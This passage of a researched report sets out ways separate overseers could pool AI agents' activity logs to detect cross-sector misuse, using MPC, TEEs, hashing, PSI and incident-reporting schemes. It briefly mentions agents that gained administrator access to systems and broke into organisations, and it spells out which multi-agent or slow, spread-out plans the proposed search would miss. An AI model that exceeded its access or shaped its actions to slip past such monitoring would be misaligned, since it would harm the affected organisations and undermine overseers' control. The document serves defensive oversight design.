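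An AI agent can't plug a device into a server, but it might gain administrator control of one, as OpenAI's agents did with a supporting system. Overseers that used TEEs would need to install patches quickly and keep the machines in a guarded building run by someone they trusted. If they could do this, a TEE would be much simpler than MPC for most queries. MPC is safer against a single dishonest operator, because no one machine holds the full data.

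### Clean rooms and pseudonyms

A clean room is a cloud service in which several organisations combine their data and run only the queries they have approved. Khambhati, Lee and colleagues (2025) argue in *Secure Agents* that existing clean rooms limit which computations users can run, and that MPC takes orders of magnitude more resources than ordinary processing. Their alternative, Flexroom, is a virtual clean room. Its "secure agent" is an identity that all the parties control jointly, not an AI agent.

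The parties use secure multi-party computation (MPC) to operate a shared cloud identity, so no single party has its credentials. The identity instructs cloud services to carry out the agreed computation, which runs at ordinary speed. MPC handles only the instructions, so its overhead is small relative to a long computation. The design protects the parties from one another, but they still have to trust the cloud services that process the data. This is awkward for overseers of AI agents, because one of the firms they supervise might run the search.

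An even simpler arrangement is to replace identifiers with keyed hashes. All six overseers would use the same secret key and send the resulting pseudonyms, along with each action's time and details, to an analyst who didn't have the key. Hashing a million identifiers takes about a second. The analyst could then run all three queries with ordinary software and try new ones at will.

Pseudonyms hide names but not behaviour, so someone who knew that a journalist's agent had booked a train at 9:02 and a clinic appointment at 9:40 could search for those two events and read everything else the agent did that day. The arrangement also fails if any overseer gives the analyst the key. It may be acceptable for a short trial with trusted staff but would be a poor basis for a permanent system.

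### The Singapore pool

Five banks in Singapore are pooling transaction data to find scams in a trial led by the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial regulator. Deputy Prime Minister Gan Kim Yong said at the Singapore FinTech Festival on 18 November 2026 that a victim's money can pass through several institutions within minutes (The Straits Times, *S'pore unveils AI missions to fight financial crime*). A bank that sees only its own transactions may not recognise the scam.

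In the MAS trial, the banks hash account numbers so that only the contributing bank can identify them, according to The Business Times' *MAS partners banking industry to tap AI, machine learning*. Authorised staff use the data in a monitored environment, and MAS plans to delete it after the trial. CANARIE's current programme is closer to plain pooling, because institutions send it complete logs in plain text. Arpaci and colleagues note that sending logs this way is also common with companies that run security monitoring for others.

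Hashing protects accounts less well when the data must be used to trace money. A payment can be followed from one bank to another only if the receiving account has the same hash in both banks' data. But the sending bank knows that account number from the payment, so it could recognise the account if it gained access to the pool. Much of the protection therefore comes from the monitored environment.

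The trial has not yet shown how much pooling improves detection. CNA's *MAS flags major AI, quantum computing risks to financial institutions* says that findings are due in 2027, and MAS will start designing a larger system early that year. Even a good result would apply only partly to AI agents, because the five banks have a common regulator and record similar transactions, while six sector overseers would have neither a common regulator nor similar records.

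### Incident reporting

Organisations could tell each other when something goes wrong instead of searching one another's logs. In August 2026, the Open Secure AI Alliance, which has more than 120 members, including Nvidia and Cisco, proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE) for this purpose. Members would report unauthorised access to other organisations' systems, leaks of confidential information and certain near misses, according to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026). They would have to preserve prompts, tool calls, permissions and credentials.

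The draft asks members to notify affected organisations as soon as possible and to send SAFE a confidential report within four business days. A preliminary public report would follow within 30 days where appropriate, and an update on repairs within 90. SAFE offers no legal protection to companies that report damaging facts about themselves, which may discourage them from reporting.

Reports of near misses could be especially useful. A security specialist quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* points out that when an agent tests a boundary and fails, the incident rarely becomes public, although others running similar systems would benefit from knowing about it. Overseers could also use such reports to write better versions of Query B.

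On 16 October 2026, the US agencies NIST, the NSA and CISA published ten voluntary practices for incidents during the training and testing of highly capable agents. According to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*, the practices include keeping tamper-resistant, time-stamped logs that agents can't alter. Under them, developers would also notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised, share timelines and transcripts with them, and send details of incidents and near misses to NIST and the NSA.

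The Mitiga executive argues in TechRadar that the practices neglect victims. Most organisations that agents have broken into weren't training or testing agents themselves, so the document isn't mainly addressed to them. It recommends monitoring the model, its surrounding software, the host and the network, but doesn't name accounts and access tokens, whose records are the most likely to contain a linking key.

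If SAFE's four-day limit had applied from 12 August in the Medicare case, OpenAI would have had to file its confidential report by 18 August, about three weeks before it emailed the Australian agency. But the limit would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, because nobody can report an incident before recognising it. This is a serious limitation for cross-sector plans, in which no single organisation might notice anything wrong.

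### A search in three stages

The overseers could combine several of these approaches, so that inexpensive methods narrow the search before anyone sees full records:

1. Every hour, the overseers run over-threshold PSI on the identifiers from the last 24 hours, with a threshold of three.
2. They enter the matching agents' times and actions into MPC, which checks for the sequence in Query B.
3. Investigators seek legal authority to see the records of the few agents that remain.

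The 24-hour window avoids the gaps between hourly batches but, like any overlapping windows, also reveals roughly when some agents acted.

| Stage | Agents left | Computing time | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSI | About 15,860 | Under 1 second for the aggregator | Each overseer learns which of its agents appear in at least three logs |
| MPC | About 25, or 125 with many honest look-alikes | 3 to 4 seconds locally | The overseers learn which agents match the sequence |
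| Disclosure | Those that investigators pursue | None | Investigators see the agents' records |

The computing times are estimates, and the 25 and 125 depend on the invented figures used earlier for Query B.

The PSI stage would miss every plan that touches only two sectors, spreads its actions over more than a day, or lacks a shared linking key, and MPC can't recover the plans that PSI misses. The plans without a shared key include many in which an operator divides the work among several agents.

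For logs of the size in the example, the PSI stage may not be worthwhile. It shortens the MPC computation from about a minute to a few seconds, but it reveals thousands of innocent matches that MPC alone would keep hidden. The overseers could instead use circuit PSI, which passes the matches to MPC as secret shares without revealing them, though most such protocols are for two parties.

The PSI stage becomes much more useful with longer logs. If each agent left 1,000 entries in a log instead of ten, MPC would take around three hours on the full logs, which is too long for an hourly search, but about ten minutes on the matching agents' entries. PSI would take no longer, because it uses each identifier only once however many entries the agent has.

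Getting legal authority is likely to be the slowest part. To keep records from being deleted while a court decides whether to order disclosure, investigators could first ask for preservation, which requires an organisation to keep specified records but not to hand them over. The Budapest Convention, an international treaty on cybercrime, already provides for this with stored computer data. The court should see the reason for each request, because a match in the first two stages shows only that an agent followed a pattern, which doesn't mean it did anything wrong.

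### Why adoption lags

Setting up such a system would take much longer than running it. The OECD published a report on privacy-enhancing technologies on 5 November 2026. According to Biometric Update's *Privacy-enhancing technologies boom, but adoption lags*, research on these technologies grew 20-fold between 2015 and 2025, but adoption has not kept pace.

Pilots take 12 to 18 months, and young companies can run out of money while they wait. Cryptographers and privacy engineers are scarce and expensive. Buyers often don't know which methods are ready, and they struggle to value the harm prevented. Data protection law restricts banks' sharing of customer data, while anti-money-laundering law encourages it.

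Inpher, an early MPC company, raised more than $25 million and had well-known partners but ran into all of these problems. Arcium acquired Inpher's technology and team in 2024. Overseers that depended on a small supplier would need a plan for keeping the system running if the supplier failed.

Six public overseers would probably find adoption harder than two banks would. They would have to agree on log formats, queries and legal powers, and hire experts. The computers may cost little by comparison, since one large server was enough for the CANARIE test.

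The report also describes a British and American study of childhood cancer in which the technology saved time. The study kept patient records behind each side's firewall, combined the results in a TEE and added noise to the output. Approval of its data arrangements took about two months instead of more than a year. The team planned the rules for using the data from the start, let its partners check the code and tested the system on artificial records first.
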